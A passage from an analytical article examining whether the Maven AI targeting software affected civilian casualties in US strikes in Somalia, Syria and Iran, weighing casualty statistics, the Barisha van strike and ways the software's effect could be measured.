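| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike.

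Maven could have contributed to the rise in strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets. But the largest increase came in 2017, when Maven was in Somalia for at most the last few weeks of the year. The think tank New America counted 13 US strikes and ground raids there in 2016, 38 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 55 in 2019 up to October (Defense One, 2019).

The higher toll per strike is closer to what worse recognition would produce, but the numbers are small, at about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). The difference is six percentage points, with a 95% range from about −4 to +17, so chance alone could explain it.

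The rules for strikes had also changed. US forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. President Trump loosened those rules by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and he let lower-level commanders approve strikes. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes the same changes. According to Bot Mutiny, the military also used private contractors more.

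A force that accepts more risk to civilians will probably harm more of them, whatever software it uses. Suppose the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14% to 28%, and Maven brought it down to 21%. The software would then have prevented a quarter of the harmful strikes, and the record would look the way it does now. It would also look that way if the rules had raised the share only to 17% and Maven had made it worse. (The 28% and 17% are invented.)

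Each period also mixes different conditions. The new rules were in force by April 2017, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. The "after" period includes the time when special operators had Maven disconnected. A better comparison would set the months between the rule change and December 2017 against later months in which the operators were using the software, though that would leave even fewer strikes.

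### Counting the dead

Casualty counts also lack a reliable ground truth. In 2019 US Africa Command said its airstrikes had killed no civilians since April 2018. It denied reports by Amnesty International and a Somali human rights group that US strikes and raids had killed several civilians in the previous few years, according to Defense One. When Airwars first published its Somalia data, the command had admitted two civilian deaths in more than a decade. Airwars put the likely number since 2007 at 71 to 139, and local sources alleged up to 284.

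A later Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, raises the likely number of deaths to between 91 and 167, based on 37 incidents. The November analysis lists about 40 incidents in four years, with at least 104 deaths, which is more than that page's minimum for the whole campaign. It therefore seems to include weaker allegations that the earlier estimate left out, unless Airwars has since added or upgraded cases. A broader definition would not bias the comparison if Airwars applied it equally to both periods. But if local reporters paid more attention as the strikes multiplied, they would have recorded a larger share of the later deaths.

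Newer data from Somalia will be harder to use. In *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, DeCamp (2026) counts 106 strikes the command had acknowledged by 3 December 2026, but the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

The analysis weakens the claim that Maven's arrival brought a visible improvement in Somalia, but it can't show that the software caused the extra deaths. Shabibi accepts this limit, and writes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. There is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but nobody has measured its effect. It may have reduced harm, increased it or made little difference.

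### Which strikes used the software

The military may not have this information in usable form. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), said Maven had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. His brother said al-Rawi was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it.

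Reporters for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) asked whether AI had caused the error. A Centcom spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

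Even if AI was used in the strike, al-Rawi's death may not have been a recognition error. If the car was the intended target, the software could have identified it correctly while everyone overlooked the student.

A complete list of strikes with and without Maven would help if it were long enough. If the share of strikes that harm civilians fell from 20% to 15%, a study would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The two kinds would also have to be comparable. If commanders use Maven mainly for strikes on moving vehicles at night, those strikes may go wrong more often for reasons unrelated to the software.

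### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strikes killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

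The US military rejects this account. Centcom said that the van kept coming and accelerated after a helicopter fired warning shots, and that the men then ran towards the compound, which troops took as hostile intent. It classified the two dead men as combatants and called the allegations of civilian casualties "not credible".

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined a redacted copy of the military's report, which NPR had sued to obtain. The van drove 165 metres along a road towards American troops before anyone tried to stop it. The warning shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Driving at 15 miles an hour on an unlit road, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react.

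A pilot thought explosions from the van after the first hit meant it was carrying weapons, but the report could not establish what had exploded. The military also accepted that nobody had fired from the van and, according to Airwars, found no evidence that the men were armed. The Pentagon reopened the case (Estrin, 2024) but never released the results.

Maven's reported detection was correct, since there was a vehicle on the road, and the human observers had missed it. In an image test, this would count as a hit for the software and a miss for the observers. Troops then had to judge separately whether the men inside were a threat, and they did so within about a minute. They knew that the van was heading for the compound and had not stopped, and that there had just been fighting nearby.

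If Barakat is telling the truth, the answer was wrong, and the correct detection helped to bring about the deaths. If the military is right, the same detection protected the soldiers 344 metres up the road. The software's score would be the same either way. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, told NPR that this was a "misidentification", meaning that troops mistook civilians for enemies. The software had correctly recognised a van, so no test of vehicle recognition would record an error.

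Finding more vehicles also means judging more of them. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles pass near a series of raids. Soldiers notice 60 and wrongly attack one in 20 of those, which makes three. If software raises the number they notice to 90 and their judgement stays the same, they will wrongly attack four or five. (These rates are invented.)

Maven's vehicle was probably, but not certainly, Barakat's van. NPR's account of the military report says that troops saw the van approaching and doesn't mention software, though they could have started watching it after an alert. Airwars' record of the raid also cites a local report that aircraft attacked several moving cars.

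The military's report would be poor evidence on recognition errors even without the redactions. Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the military judged whether the troops acted reasonably on what they knew, but did not properly assess whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants. The statistics can therefore omit such mistakes when they were reasonable.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

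There have been far more strikes in the 2026 war with Iran than in Somalia, but almost all the published figures are totals. The total rose from more than 1,000 targets on the first day to 7,800 by the time of Bateman and Manson's interview in March and 11,000 by the 32nd day, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026).

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. They included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which together make up only about 38% of the total. The categories record what planners believed they were hitting, and an error count would have to check those beliefs. The White House said that all the targets were legitimate, but The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian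 facilities.

None of these accounts gives the number of targets that recognition software found. Many fixed sites came from lists that analysts had compiled over decades, and Albergotti reports that the military's AI is mostly designed to help identify unknown or moving targets. An error rate for the software would need to cover those targets separately. Calculating it would also require the number of false detections that people rejected before a strike, and an inspection of each site afterwards to establish what had been there.

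The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax. Officials have instead talked about responsibility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The best-documented error of the campaign, the strike on the school in Minab, seems to have come from an outdated record, so it provides little evidence of how well the software reads images.

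### Could better recognition spare civilians?

Software can plausibly save lives when it detects a bystander near a target that commanders have already chosen, because the detection gives troops a reason to wait. At Barisha, the detection instead gave troops something new to attack.

Manson described teams of five who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot, and said that in Afghanistan Maven began to pick up people whom the human screeners had not seen. The best evidence from a real operation is still the video of the shepherd, whom the software found much sooner than the analyst did. Deza and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence. In their experiment, observers helped by a network wrongly marked fewer unarmed people as armed, though nobody was going to fire at the people in those scenes.

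Casualty research suggests that militaries could get better at identifying civilians. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises a study of 884 American and US-led air operations between 2007 and May 2025, which killed or wounded at least 3,336 civilians. Wes Bryant, who used to work on civilian protection at the Pentagon, said that failures to identify civilians contributed to many of the deaths in attacks at night and around dawn, when a target may be at home with his family. An overhead camera can't see people under a roof, so software would help only if it had counted them entering the house earlier. The study also linked the casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept, which recognition software can't change.

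Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians", but Bot Mutiny gives no figures from the company to support this. Kraus raises the possibility that more efficient targeting could instead lead decision-makers to order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk. If strikes increased by a factor of 2.4, as they did in Somalia, the share that harm civilians would have to fall by 58% to keep the number of harmful strikes the same. More civilians could therefore die even if software made each strike safer, although commanders would be the ones deciding to strike more often.

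The Pentagon could test the narrower claim about bystanders with video it already has. It has released more than 1,000 civilian harm assessments, and some of the strikes they cover presumably went ahead because nobody had seen the civilians. Testers could mix the surviving footage of those strikes with video of strikes where no civilians were present. Analysts would then review it with and without the software, under the original time limits and without being told which videos showed civilians. The testers would need to count the civilians found in time and the lawful strikes that would have been delayed or stopped because the software marked civilians who weren't there.
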